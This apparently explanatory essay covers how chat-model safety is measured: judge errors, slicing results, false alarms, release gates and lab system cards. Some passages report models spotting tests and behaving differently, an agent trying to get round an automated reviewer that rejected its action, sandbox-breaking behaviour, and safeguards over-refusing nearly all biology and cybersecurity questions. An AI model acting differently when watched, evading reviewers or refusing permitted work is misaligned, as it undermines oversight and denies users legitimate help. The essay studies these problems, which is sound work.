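A judge's error rate can sound low but still be large compared with the refusal rate it is used to measure. Knight and colleagues report that their over-refusal judge was 95.5% accurate, which means it was wrong 4.5% of the time, while the 26 models they tested refused 4.3% of the harmless prompts on average. The errors cannot be spread evenly across answers, because some models were recorded as refusing 1% or less of the prompts, but they could still distort a comparison between two models whose refusal rates differ by a percentage point or two.

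Judging errors also affect harm scores. The FORTRESS panel agreed with human judgements 89% of the time. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, changing the judge reversed the apparent effect of preference tuning on HarmBench. An evaluator comparing two versions of a model should at least use the same judge, instructions and answer length for both, and have people check a sample of the answers from each.

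### Disputed labels and evasive answers

People may also disagree about whether a model should refuse a prompt. In the study by Li and colleagues, models declined 95% of requests about violent crime but only 47% of requests for specialised advice, although a safety classifier had labelled all of them unsafe. Some of the specialised advice the models gave may have been harmful, but some may have been reasonable because the classifier had labelled the prompt too strictly.

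Yuan and colleagues had a similar problem when they sorted prompts by intent, because their model judge tended to be cautious and labeled some prompts malicious that could have had a legitimate purpose. A useful answer to such a prompt can count as a safety failure if the test classes the prompt as harmful, while a refusal counts as over-refusal if another test classes it as harmless. An evaluator can have several people label each disputed prompt and check whether the result changes after removing the prompts they disagree on.

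Evasive answers can pass tests for both harmful answers and needless refusals, because they give no harmful help and may contain no refusal phrase. Tests also classify them differently. One version of the StrongREJECT instructions, reproduced in *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), counts an answer with no specific useful information as a refusal. SORRY-Bench counts partial help as compliance, according to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026).

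Li and colleagues developed a taxonomy that captures some of these differences. They first record whether the model delivered all, part or none of what the user asked for, regardless of what it claimed to be doing. When the model delivered none of it, they also record the reason it gave and whether it provided an alternative. In their data, 39% of refusals contained some alternative help. To find evasive answers on borderline prompts, an evaluator would also have to rate how useful each answer was, as Yuan and colleagues did.

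### Models that recognise a test

Some models write in their reasoning that a prompt looks like a test. Their safety scores could be misleading if they behave differently with real users. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that compliance varies with the kind of test a model suspects, and that models are more likely to comply when they believe the test is measuring their capabilities.

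Feng and colleagues looked for a cause inside open models. They identified the neurons whose activity changed most when a model mentioned a test, and held 5,000 of them at their normal level. This reduced the share of answers that mentioned a test from between 12.6% and 51.8%, depending on the model and the prompts, to at most 1.4%. One model, QwQ-32B, also refused less often.

The model's refusals fell even in answers that had never mentioned a test, and written remarks about tests accounted for only 4–10% of the fall, so the explanation is not simply that the model recognized the test and behaved well in response. Many of the neurons also contributed directly to refusal. When the researchers preserved that contribution, they recovered about half of the lost refusals while still suppressing the remarks about tests.

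These results give developers a reason to include prompts from real conversations in their tests, as Yuan and colleagues did, because such prompts probably give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. The results do not show how much safer models appear in tests than in ordinary use.

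## Reporting results by type of prompt

Like a win rate, scores for harm and over-refusal are averages over many prompts, so they can hide a decline on one kind of request. An evaluator can look for such declines by dividing the prompts into slices and reporting a result for each. Which declines show up depends on how the evaluator chooses the slices.

### Ways to choose slices

Evaluators often group prompts by topic. OpenAI groups harmful prompts by the part of its content policy they test, such as harassment or self-harm, and a medical evaluator might group questions by specialty. Topics are easy to understand, and developers can use a poor result to identify which training data to examine. But one topic can include both trivial and deadly requests. Medication, for example, covers questions about both a painkiller's side effects and its lethal dose. Grouping by risk or severity separates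 them, but someone has to judge how serious each prompt is.

Evaluators can also slice results by the user's age, background or language. *PROMPT2BOX* (2026), which groups prompts by how general or specific they are, reports that a larger model still had mostly low scores on multilingual prompts. The model also failed on small groups of very specific prompts in areas where it otherwise did well, so even a sensible topic slice may be too broad to show such failures.

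All these methods need labels. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which automatically searches for slices where two language models differ, points out that slicing by recorded information works only if someone recorded the relevant property.

### Failures in unlabelled groups

Much of the concern about unlabelled subsets of data comes from medical imaging. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, use the term "hidden stratification" for datasets that contain important but unlabelled groups of patients. A model can do badly on such a group while its overall score stays high.

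One of their examples is a model that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it, which was 87% overall. The score was 94% for patients who had a chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat a collapsed lung, and 77% for patients without one, who were untreated and at greater risk of dying. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients who were already receiving treatment.

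A radiologist found this problem by reviewing the model's mistakes and noticing that many of the missed cases had no drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried two other approaches. In the first, an expert labels the subgroups in advance. This showed that a hip-fracture model detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. In the second, an algorithm groups X-rays that the model represents similarly. In one group with many errors, 17% of the patients had drains, compared with 84% in a group with few errors. The same algorithm did not separate the known subgroups well on a set of bone and joint X-rays.

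Each approach can miss failures. An expert can label only the groups they think of, and a person reading mistakes may overlook a rare pattern. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains that training teaches a network to ignore variation that seems irrelevant to its task, so clusters built from its internal representations may not show failures caused by that variation.

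A chat model could have a fault like the chest-drain one if it recognised harmful requests mainly by alarming words. It would do well on a harm test full of such words but badly on harmful requests that were calmly worded. An evaluator who split the results only by topic would see a slightly lower score in every topic and might not find the cause.

### A study of clinicians' votes

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) compares preference with safety in medicine. Its data come from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians choose the better of two answers to a medical question without seeing the models' names. Clinicians also score answers from −2 to +2 on criteria that include harmlessness and accuracy, and a score of −1 or lower counts as a failure. The data include 26,804 comparisons of answers from 13 models, and more than 736 clinicians contributed.

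Elhassan and colleagues call an answer "dangerous" if it fails on harmlessness or accuracy. The table lists the three highest and three lowest rates of dangerous answers among the specialties they highlight.

| Specialty | "Dangerous" | Failed on accuracy | Failed on harmlessness | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology ECG | 89.9% | 86.9% | 24.4% | 1,226 |
| Pathology | 38.2% | 36.2% | 31.2% | 1,360 |
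| Diagnostics | 34.6% | 32.7% | 25.0% | 52 |
| Reproductive health | 3.6% | 2.9% | 1.4% | 2,084 |
| Endocrinology | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 218 |
| General surgery | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 41 |

A hospital deciding whether to use these models to read ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) would learn very little from an overall failure rate. But "dangerous" is a broad label. Most of the ECG failures were for accuracy, and clinicians gave a failing harmlessness score about a quarter of the time.

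The lowest rates are also uncertain. The endocrinology rate reflects about one failure in 218 answers. General surgery had no failures, but with only 41 answers, its true rate could be as high as about 7%, above the rate for reproductive health.

The prompts also differed between specialties. Endocrinology prompts averaged about 16 words, compared with 98 for intensive care, so endocrinology may look safe partly because its questions were simpler. Scores can also vary widely within a specialty. Infectious diseases had one of the highest average harmlessness scores, 1.41, but its average was 1.58 on short prompts and −0.19 on the longest ones, those with more than 57 words. Only about eight of the 44 prompts were that long, so the low score is a reason to collect more long prompts rather than firm evidence of a problem.

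### Do preferred models fail more often?

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that clinicians' preferences are a poor proxy for safety, citing in part a correlation of −0.61 between the models' preference ranking and their failure rates on harmlessness. However, the preference scores and failure rates in their main table give a correlation of about −0.06. The table omits one of the 13 models, but that model would have to be very different from the rest to explain the difference between the two correlations.

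The published correlation is also ambiguous. If it uses preference scores, a negative value means that preferred models failed less often, which would count against the conclusion. If it uses rank numbers, where 1 is the most preferred, a negative value means that preferred models failed more often. The table supports neither pattern, although 12 models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction.

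Some of the text does not match the table either. Elhassan and colleagues write that some of the most preferred models had negative average scores for harmlessness and accuracy. In the table, every harmlessness average is positive, and the only negative accuracy average belongs to the model ranked ninth of 12 on preference.

They also contrast the most preferred model, which failed on harmlessness 18.0% of the time, with a "more conservative" one, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which failed 7.2% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks second on preference, so the comparison suggests that two similarly popular models can have very different failure rates. It does not show that clinicians rejected a safer model.

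Failure rates from different parts of the paper are hard to combine. The five models tested on ECGs have ECG failure rates of 35% to 53% in the main table, well below the 86.9% for accuracy in the specialty table. Harmlessness failure rates were 22% on short prompts and 37% on long ones, but no model in the main table has a rate above 18%. The tables may count failures differently.

A larger problem is that the models did not all answer the same questions. Clinicians in each specialty chose models that suited their work, and only some models received images. A model given many ECGs could therefore have a higher overall failure rate than an equally good one given only text. Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against using their table to rank the models by safety.

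### Votes and safety scores on the same question

Comparing two answers to the same question avoids this problem. For 5,168 comparisons, Elhassan and colleagues had both a clinician's vote and that clinician's scores for the two answers.

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Same score | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

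Clinicians chose the answer they had scored as less harmless in only 4.0% of votes. In 46.0%, the chosen answer scored no better on harmlessness, but most of these were ties. When the two harmlessness scores differed, clinicians chose the safer answer about 93% of the time. This agreement is hard to reconcile with the claim that preference is a poor proxy for safety.

The agreement between the vote and the score may be partly artificial because the same clinician gave both. Clinicians may score an answer more generously after choosing it, and neither the vote nor the score will reflect a harm they did not notice.

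The ties are a better reason not to rely on votes, because two answers with the same harmlessness score may both be dangerous. A developer who wants to know how often a model gives dangerous answers needs the scores themselves.

Elhassan and colleagues also tested which features of an answer best predicted the votes. Length, clarity and completeness together scored 0.588, slightly better than the 0.551 for harmlessness and accuracy, on a scale where higher means a better fit. All the features together scored 0.731, far less than the sum, so the two groups largely contain the same information. Completeness can also be a safety matter in medicine, for example when an answer leaves out a warning sign. These results are therefore weak evidence that clinicians put style ahead of safety.

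Refusals and advice to seek urgent care predicted almost none of the votes. Clinicians may still have disliked refusals, but models refused only about 1.5% of the time, so even a strong dislike would explain little of the overall pattern.

### Averages and the choice of weights

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) separated helpful from harmful behaviour in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. They turned 26 existing and newly submitted benchmarks into 809 yes-or-no measures. A model passes a positive measure by doing something helpful, such as encouraging a student to reason, and a negative one by avoiding something harmful, such as excessive flattery. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user in conversations of up to six turns with ten models, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged the results.

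The models' pass rates varied more on avoiding harm, where they ranged from 29.8% to 68.4%, than on helpful behaviour, where they ranged from 59.2% to 75.1%. The table shows five of the ten models. The last column weights each benchmark equally.

| Model | Helpful behaviour | Avoiding harm | Avoiding harm, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 75.1% | 68.4% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
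| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.0% | 63.6% | 59.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.5% | 64.3% | 58.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68.5% | 49.9% | 48.0% |

Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash are only 2 points apart on helpful behaviour but more than 14 points apart on avoiding harm. Still, the rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.94, so a test of helpful behaviour alone would have put the models in roughly the right order. But it would have greatly understated how much they differed in avoiding harm.

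The main results give every conversation equal weight, so benchmarks with more measures count for more. Two of the benchmarks supply just over half of the negative measures. If each benchmark gets equal weight instead, GPT-5.6 Luna falls from second to fourth on avoiding harm and Claude Sonnet 5 rises from fourth to second. The models in second to fourth place are then within 0.8 points of each other, so the change in rank overstates the difference between them. GPT-5.6 Terra ranks first under both methods.

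Models can also rank differently in a single category than they do overall. GLM-5.2 ranked ninth on helpful behaviour overall but first on a benchmark of support for creative work. On the project's public site, GPT-5.6 Luna has a higher overall grade than Claude Sonnet 5 but a lower one for avoiding sycophancy.

A very low score may also come from a fault in the test. All ten models failed every negative measure in a benchmark about intruding on users' planning, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say they need to check the scoring before attributing the failures to the models. The simulated users also put the models under pressure, so these rates don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

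### The categories in OpenAI's GPT-5.1 report

OpenAI reports safety results by category when it releases a model. *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compares two new models with their predecessors, including the October 2025 version of Instant. The table shows the percentage of answers that did not break OpenAI's policies.

| Category | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5 Instant | GPT-5.1 Instant |
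|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 86.5 | 86.0 | 80.7 | 85.3 |
| Violent illicit behaviour | 95.4 | 93.4 | 86.2 | 91.8 |
| Personal data | 96.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Harassment | 81.5 | 74.7 | 74.5 | 83.6 |
| Hate | 88.3 | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.7 |
| Extremism | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.8 | 98.9 |
| Violence | 94.6 | 93.0 | 95.3 | 93.8 |
| Sexual content | 90.6 | 89.5 | 95.1 | 91.7 |
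| Sexual content involving minors | 95.3 | 90.1 | 96.1 | 95.7 |
| Self-harm (intent) | 95.9 | 95.8 | 89.3 | 90.9 |
| Self-harm (instructions) | 97.9 | 95.0 | 94.3 | 95.0 |
| Mental health | 46.6 | 68.4 | 94.4 | 88.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 81.2 | 78.5 | 98.6 | 94.5 |

The Thinking model's plain average across the 13 categories barely changed, from 88.5% to 88.3%, but ten categories got worse. A gain of almost 22 points on mental health offset nearly all of their losses. OpenAI described the declines on harassment, hate and disallowed sexual content as "light regressions" and said it was working on them.

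The average for the Instant model rose from 91.0% to 92.2%, but its rate of unsafe answers rose from 5.6% to 11.7% on mental health and from 1.4% to 5.5% on emotional reliance, which concerns unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI had made this model more conversational, which may have contributed to the change, although the company did not test whether it did.

OpenAI built these prompts around conversations that earlier models had handled badly, because its models already scored so well on the older tests that there was little room to show progress. The failure rates are therefore much higher than in ordinary use. Choosing prompts this way probably also favours new models, because the older ones start with known failures. It is therefore more worrying when a new model does worse than an older one on these prompts.

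OpenAI also measured some behaviour in A/B tests with real users. GPT-5.1 Thinking improved on emotional reliance in these tests, with high statistical confidence, even though it got worse on the separate set of difficult prompts. Both results can be right, since a model may handle common conversations better and extreme ones worse. Most of the other A/B results were uncertain because the behaviour was rare and the tests were small.

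### False alarms among many categories

The GPT-5.1 report does not give the number of prompts in each category, so readers cannot tell which changes could be due to chance. For example, the score on personal data rose from 96.6% to 100%, which could reflect a change in one answer out of 29.

Checking many categories also produces false alarms. Suppose nothing has changed in any of 13 categories, and the evaluator flags a category when a difference that large would arise by chance 5% of the time. If the categories are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

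$$1 - 0.95^{13} \approx 0.49$$

or about 49%. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI used a looser threshold of 10% and did not adjust for the number of categories. It had the new GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last answer in a sample of past ChatGPT conversations, then compared the results with those of GPT-5.5. Two changes passed the threshold. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and bad answers on mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. With this threshold, an evaluator should expect about one false alarm for every ten unchanged categories, so either result could be chance.

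Evaluators can limit false alarms by using a stricter threshold. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of categories, so 5% becomes about 0.4% for 13 categories. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and aims to limit the share of flagged results that are false alarms. It ranks the results from least to most likely to arise by chance and allows a looser threshold further down the list.

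Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) show in *Measurement Under Selection* how much correcting for multiple comparisons can change results. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 115 questions about long documents and compared its error rates across 34 properties of the questions, such as question type. In the half of the data they searched first, 20 properties showed a gap of at least 10 percentage points, but none remained statistically significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. One property had passed an uncorrected test with a gap of 36 points, which shrank to 5 points in the other half of the data.

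Stricter checks also miss real problems. In a simulation by Repantis and colleagues with two sets of 80 questions, one property raised the error rate by 15 points, but their method confirmed this effect less than 9% of the time. A developer looking for safety regressions may therefore want to use a loose threshold to decide what to investigate, then run a larger test on new prompts. A false alarm leads to some extra testing, while a missed regression may reach users.

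A decline in a score can also be only partly real. When GPT-5.2 Instant scored lower than GPT-5.1 Instant on a jailbreak test, OpenAI found that some of the errors came from the grader. The rest appeared to reflect a real regression on some requests for illicit help.

### Slices chosen after the results

A developer who has already seen the results can choose slices that make a model look good. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as the old one, and the developer compares them on 20 slices of 20 prompts each. If there are no ties, the new model has about a 70% chance of winning at least 14 of the 20 prompts in one or more slices. The developer could then truthfully report a win rate of 70% or more on that type of prompt.

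The choice of baseline can also hide regressions. GPT-5.1 Instant was better than the August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant in all 13 categories. It was worse than the October version in five, including a decline of only 0.4 points on sexual content involving minors. OpenAI published both comparisons, but a company that reported only the first could have claimed improvement in every category.

Changing the categories, even for a good reason, can make regressions harder to follow. By the time of GPT-5.6, OpenAI had merged harassment with hate because the two overlapped, and renamed its violence category "gore". GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70.8% on gore, compared with 80.0% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI reran the older models on the current tests, so readers could still see this decline, but they could not tell from the merged category whether harassment and hate had moved in opposite directions.

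Developers can prevent most of this by choosing the slices and the baseline before the test and publishing every result, along with the number of prompts. They should still look for unexpected failures, as the radiologist did with chest drains. But if they find a slice by searching through mistakes, it will look bad partly because they chose it for its mistakes, so they need to measure its failure rate on new prompts.

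## Deciding on a release from several measures

Which of two models is better often depends on whether they are scored on preference, harm, over-refusal or sycophancy. A developer then needs a rule for making a release decision from all four scores.

Suppose a developer has these results for a new model and the one it would replace. Both win rates are against the same third model.

| Measure | Old model | New model |
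|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 50% | 56% |
| Harmful compliance | 1% | 2% |
| Over-refusal | 6% | 3% |
| Sycophancy | 8% | 7% |

The new model is better on everything except harmful compliance, which has doubled.

### Three rules

A weighted sum combines the results into a single score, such as

$$S = W - 5H - R - Y$$

Here W is the win rate, H is harmful compliance, R is over-refusal and Y is sycophancy, all in percentage points. The weight of 5 means that the developer would accept one more point of harmful compliance if the win rate rose by five points. The old model scores 31 and the new one 36, so the developer releases the new model.

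With release gates, the developer sets a limit for each test and blocks any model that exceeds one, however well it does on the other tests. Suppose the limits are 1.5% for harmful compliance, 7% for over-refusal and 10% for sycophancy. The new model exceeds the limit for harmful compliance, so the developer blocks it.

The developer could also require a new model to be at least as good as the old one on every measure and better on at least one, which economists call a Pareto improvement. The new model does not qualify because it does worse on harmful compliance. But the old model is not a Pareto improvement over the new one either, so this rule does not rank them. The developer would probably keep the old model and continue training the new one.

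All three verdicts depend on the developer's choices. If harmful compliance had a weight above 10, the weighted sum would favour the old model. If its limit were 2.5%, the new model would pass the gates. And if the developer had never tested for harmful compliance, the new model would be a Pareto improvement.

The weights and limits are value judgements, and someone could reasonably object to a company making them for millions of users. But releasing the model with the higher win rate is also a value judgement, which in this example gives harmful compliance no weight except where voters noticed and penalised it. If the company publishes its weights and limits, outsiders can at least dispute them.

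The rules have different weaknesses. With a weighted sum, a large enough gain in win rate can make up for an increase in harm. If harmful compliance counts five times as much as win rate, 20 more points of win rate would offset a rise in harmful compliance from 1% to 5%. A gate passes a model with 1.4% harmful compliance and fails one with 1.6%, though the difference may be chance, and it ignores a rise from 0.1% to 1.4%. The Pareto rule is very sensitive to chance. If two models are equally good on four independent measures, the new one has about a 1 in 16 chance of scoring at least as well on all of them.

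### Guardrails and non-inferiority tests

Companies that test changes to websites have faced the same problem for years. In their textbook *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2020), Ron Kohavi, Diane Tang and Ya Xu recommend agreeing in advance on a main measure of success, which may be a weighted sum of several measures. They also recommend adding guardrail metrics, such as page load time, which a change isn't meant to improve but must not make much worse.

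In 2012, Kohavi and colleagues described a bug in the search engine Bing that gave users very poor results. A team that looked only at searches and revenue per person would have kept the bug, because searches rose by more than 10% and revenue by more than 30%. Both rose because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements.

For a chat model, the win rate could be the main measure, with harmful compliance, over-refusal and sycophancy as guardrails. The developer then has to decide how much worse a guardrail may get. A non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to check that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one, makes that limit explicit:

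$$H_0: p_{new} - p_{old} \ge \delta \qquad H_1: p_{new} - p_{old} < \delta$$

Here p is a model's true rate of harmful compliance, and δ is the margin, the smallest increase in that rate that the developer considers unacceptable. The null hypothesis H<sub>0</sub> is that the new model's rate is higher than the old model's by at least δ. The developer releases the new model only if the data provide strong enough evidence against H<sub>0</sub>.

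An ordinary significance test assumes that nothing has changed, so a model passes if the test set is too small to detect a difference. A non-inferiority test blocks the model in that case.

Suppose the old model's rate is 1% and the margin is one percentage point. The developer wants at most a 5% chance of passing a model whose rate has risen to 2%, and an 80% chance of passing one that is still at 1%. The number of prompts that each model must answer is

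$$n = \frac{\left(1.645\sqrt{0.0295} + 0.842\sqrt{0.0198}\right)^2}{0.01^2} \approx 1{,}600$$

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 cut off the top 5% and 20% of a normal distribution. The first square root uses the variance if the rate has doubled (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98), and the second uses the variance if it has not changed (2 × 0.01 × 0.99).

With 1,600 prompts, the old model should give about 16 harmful answers. The new one should also give about 16 if nothing has changed, and about 32 if its rate has doubled. The new model passes if it gives at most four more harmful answers than the old one. Halving the margin to half a point would require about 5,700 prompts. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt, as Miller recommends, could reduce the number of prompts needed.

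Most public harm tests are much smaller. On the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, the expected counts would be about three and six, and an ordinary one-sided test would miss the doubling about three times in four. A developer could then truthfully report "no statistically significant difference" even though the rate had doubled.

If a model must pass every test, the chance of releasing one that is too harmful stays at 5% or less, however many guardrails are added. But each added guardrail makes a good model more likely to fail. With four independent guardrails and an 80% chance of passing each, an unchanged model passes all four only 41% of the time. Raising each chance to 95% would bring this to 81%, but the harm test would need about 2,600 prompts.

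To stop small declines from adding up over several releases, a developer can also set an absolute limit or compare every new version with the same earlier version.

### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports results for harmful and harmless requests side by side. It covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. The table compares Fable 5.1 with two earlier models. Anthropic tested the API, which developers use to build their own products, without a system prompt. The claude.ai tests used the system prompt from Anthropic's chat product.

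| Model (2026) | Harmless answers, API | Over-refusal, API | Harmless answers, claude.ai | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | 96.94% | 0.01% | 99.54% | 0.59% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | 94.67% | 0% | 99.53% | 0.34% |

On the API, Fable 5.1's rate of harmful answers was 5.33%, up from 3.06% for Fable 5. Even allowing for the published margins of error, the rise was at least 1.5 points, so the model would have failed a non-inferiority test that allowed a rise of one point. On claude.ai, it would have passed that test easily, but a strict Pareto rule would have rejected it there too, over a difference of 0.01 points, well within the margin of error.

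A lab has to specify which product its release gate covers, because the claude.ai system prompt contains safety instructions that companies building on the API don't get automatically. Anthropic encourages those companies to add their own. These tests also didn't include production safeguards such as real-time monitoring, which may stop some of the harmful answers.

Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from requests about illegal substances. The model would refuse the explicit request and then add related practical detail. In one case, it declined to give an injection dose but explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic had written in July that Opus 5's harm-reduction answers were also sometimes longer and more detailed than they should be. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from late September, reports a slightly lower harmless rate than for Opus 5,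 again mainly because of requests about illegal substances.

A strict gate might have forced Anthropic to fix this earlier, but it might also have made the model worse, because many of the failing answers discouraged drug use and Anthropic deliberately graded them conservatively. The easiest way to pass would be to withhold safety advice from people who are going to inject drugs anyway. Before using this test as a gate, a developer would need to distinguish dangerous detail from useful harm-reduction advice.

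Sycophancy is less prominent in these summaries, but Anthropic's June summary compared Claude Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 4.6 on all three kinds of failure. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic, with a caveat about "wet blanket" answers. It also reported that the model refused malicious coding requests much more reliably, but that over-refusal rose.

### What OpenAI and Google publish

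In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI plots how safely its models handle harmful requests against how helpful they are on legitimate ones, and reports that Astra is a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5. Astra also adds fewer excessive or judgemental caveats. OpenAI's main chat safety tests include emotional reliance but have no separate sycophancy score.

Whether Astra is a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol depends on which measures count. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning had become less useful for detecting misbehaviour. If this measure is included, Astra is not a Pareto improvement, although it was better on many others.

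Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro compared the model with Gemini 2.5 Pro on automated tests of unsafe content and unjustified refusals. It gave the size of each change but not the underlying rates, so readers could not check either model against an absolute limit.

Anthropic and OpenAI set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and call for stronger safeguards when a model crosses one. They report their results for ordinary harmful and harmless requests without a pass mark. OpenAI writes that it tests whether a model's behaviour meets its "safety bar", but doesn't give a number for that bar.

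Even the capability thresholds can be vague. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November system card, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the new model had not reached Anthropic's second biology threshold, but complains that Anthropic does not explain what result would have counted as reaching it. In an earlier review, *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic's models had outgrown many of its tests and that the company was deciding largely by feel.

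The value of a pass mark also depends on what the test measures. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, objects that OpenAI's mental-health tests check whether an answer broke a policy, not whether it helped or harmed the user. A cold, unhelpful reply could pass such a test.

### Gates and needless refusals

A developer under pressure to pass a harm gate may accept more over-refusal. For example, Anthropic says in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly". When the safeguards block a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic warned that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, but said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

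The effect was much larger in some fields. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The model refused about 35% of the long tasks that make up the test Agents' Last Exam.

Yet in Anthropic's table, Fable 5's over-refusal rate on the API is 0.01%. The figures are compatible because Anthropic's test used different prompts and left out the production safeguards, which did the blocking. The model would have passed an over-refusal gate based on that test despite the problem, so a gate should cover the whole product that people use.

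Over-refusal of this kind can fall after release. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, including drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic described the safeguards as equally robust. These figures don't separate mistaken blocks from correct ones, but they suggest that strict safeguards can become more precise after launch.

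If a model had to meet a limit on over-refusal before release, developers would have a reason to make such improvements. With limits on both over-refusal and unsafe answers, a model that refused everything or answered everything would not pass. These limits would delay some releases, which matters if the delayed model is safer or more useful than the one people already have.

### Models that have trained for the test

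A fixed release gate also encourages developers to train for it, which can raise the score without a matching gain elsewhere, as training on Arena data can.

OpenAI tried to check for this with Astra. Half the prompts in each of its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. After Astra finished training, OpenAI also built some of its tests of whether models respect restrictions. In one of these, Astra never tried to get round an automated reviewer that had rejected its action, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs.

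New tests make it harder to compare results over time, and OpenAI warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with new ones. Rerunning older models on the new tests helps, but Astra still had an advantage on the fixed jailbreak prompts because OpenAI had designed them to defeat its earlier models.

Hidden and newly written prompts also don't help if a model detects that it is being tested. Help Net Security reports that outputs from Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those from any other recent Claude model. It also reports that Anthropic says this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic therefore also relies on evidence from outside testers, internal transcripts and monitoring during training.

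### OpenAI's promise to block releases

After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised in May 2025 to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release. It would block releases based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Until then, it had mostly used its hallucination and deception tests to track progress. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to explain the known limitations of each ChatGPT update it announced.

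OpenAI seems to have acted on parts of this. In August 2025, it listed less sycophancy among GPT-5's main advances. It now publishes safety results even for modest updates, and its *Deployment safety* page lists several from October 2026 alone. Before using Astra internally, it also introduced alignment tests that could block the model. However, it did so after a security incident involving its agents, and the tests governed staff access rather than the release of a chatbot.

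The ChatGPT update of August 2026 is a harder case. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that, in long conversations with simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse on self-harm than the model it replaced. It also did worse on gore and disallowed sexual content. OpenAI still released the model, noting that undesirable responses on self-harm had not increased in online experiments. It said it would investigate why the two results differed.

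The decision resembles the one in April 2025, when OpenAI also had a warning from one source and reassuring results from users. The 2025 results showed that people liked the model, but in 2026 OpenAI had measured the harmful behaviour itself. That is much better evidence, although an online experiment can easily miss a change in behaviour this rare.

The release did not clearly break the promise, because OpenAI never said that every decline would block a launch. A strict gate on the simulated conversations would have stopped the release. OpenAI disclosed the decline, as promised, and reported a month later that Astra had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in the same kind of test.

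Outsiders cannot tell how often the promise has changed a decision, because they see the updates OpenAI releases but may never learn about the ones it blocks.

### Whether one number is easier to enforce

A single number is practical because anyone can see whether it went up or down. With dozens of results, a company can emphasise the good ones. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Simula argues that Anthropic did this by reporting safety regressions quietly beneath a reassuring headline. One regression concerned self-harm. Anthropic disclosed it in the card's summary, after writing that the models generally performed about as well as earlier ones, and added that changes to the claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with it. Simula also notes comparable regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

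The complaint is fair, but a single score would have made these regressions harder to find. The critics could object to the headline because Anthropic had published the separate results beneath it.

A short list of release gates, published before the tests, would be almost as easy to check as a single number. Each gate would need a named test, a limit, a baseline and a minimum number of prompts. A developer could still release a model that failed a gate, but would have to explain the decision to release it.

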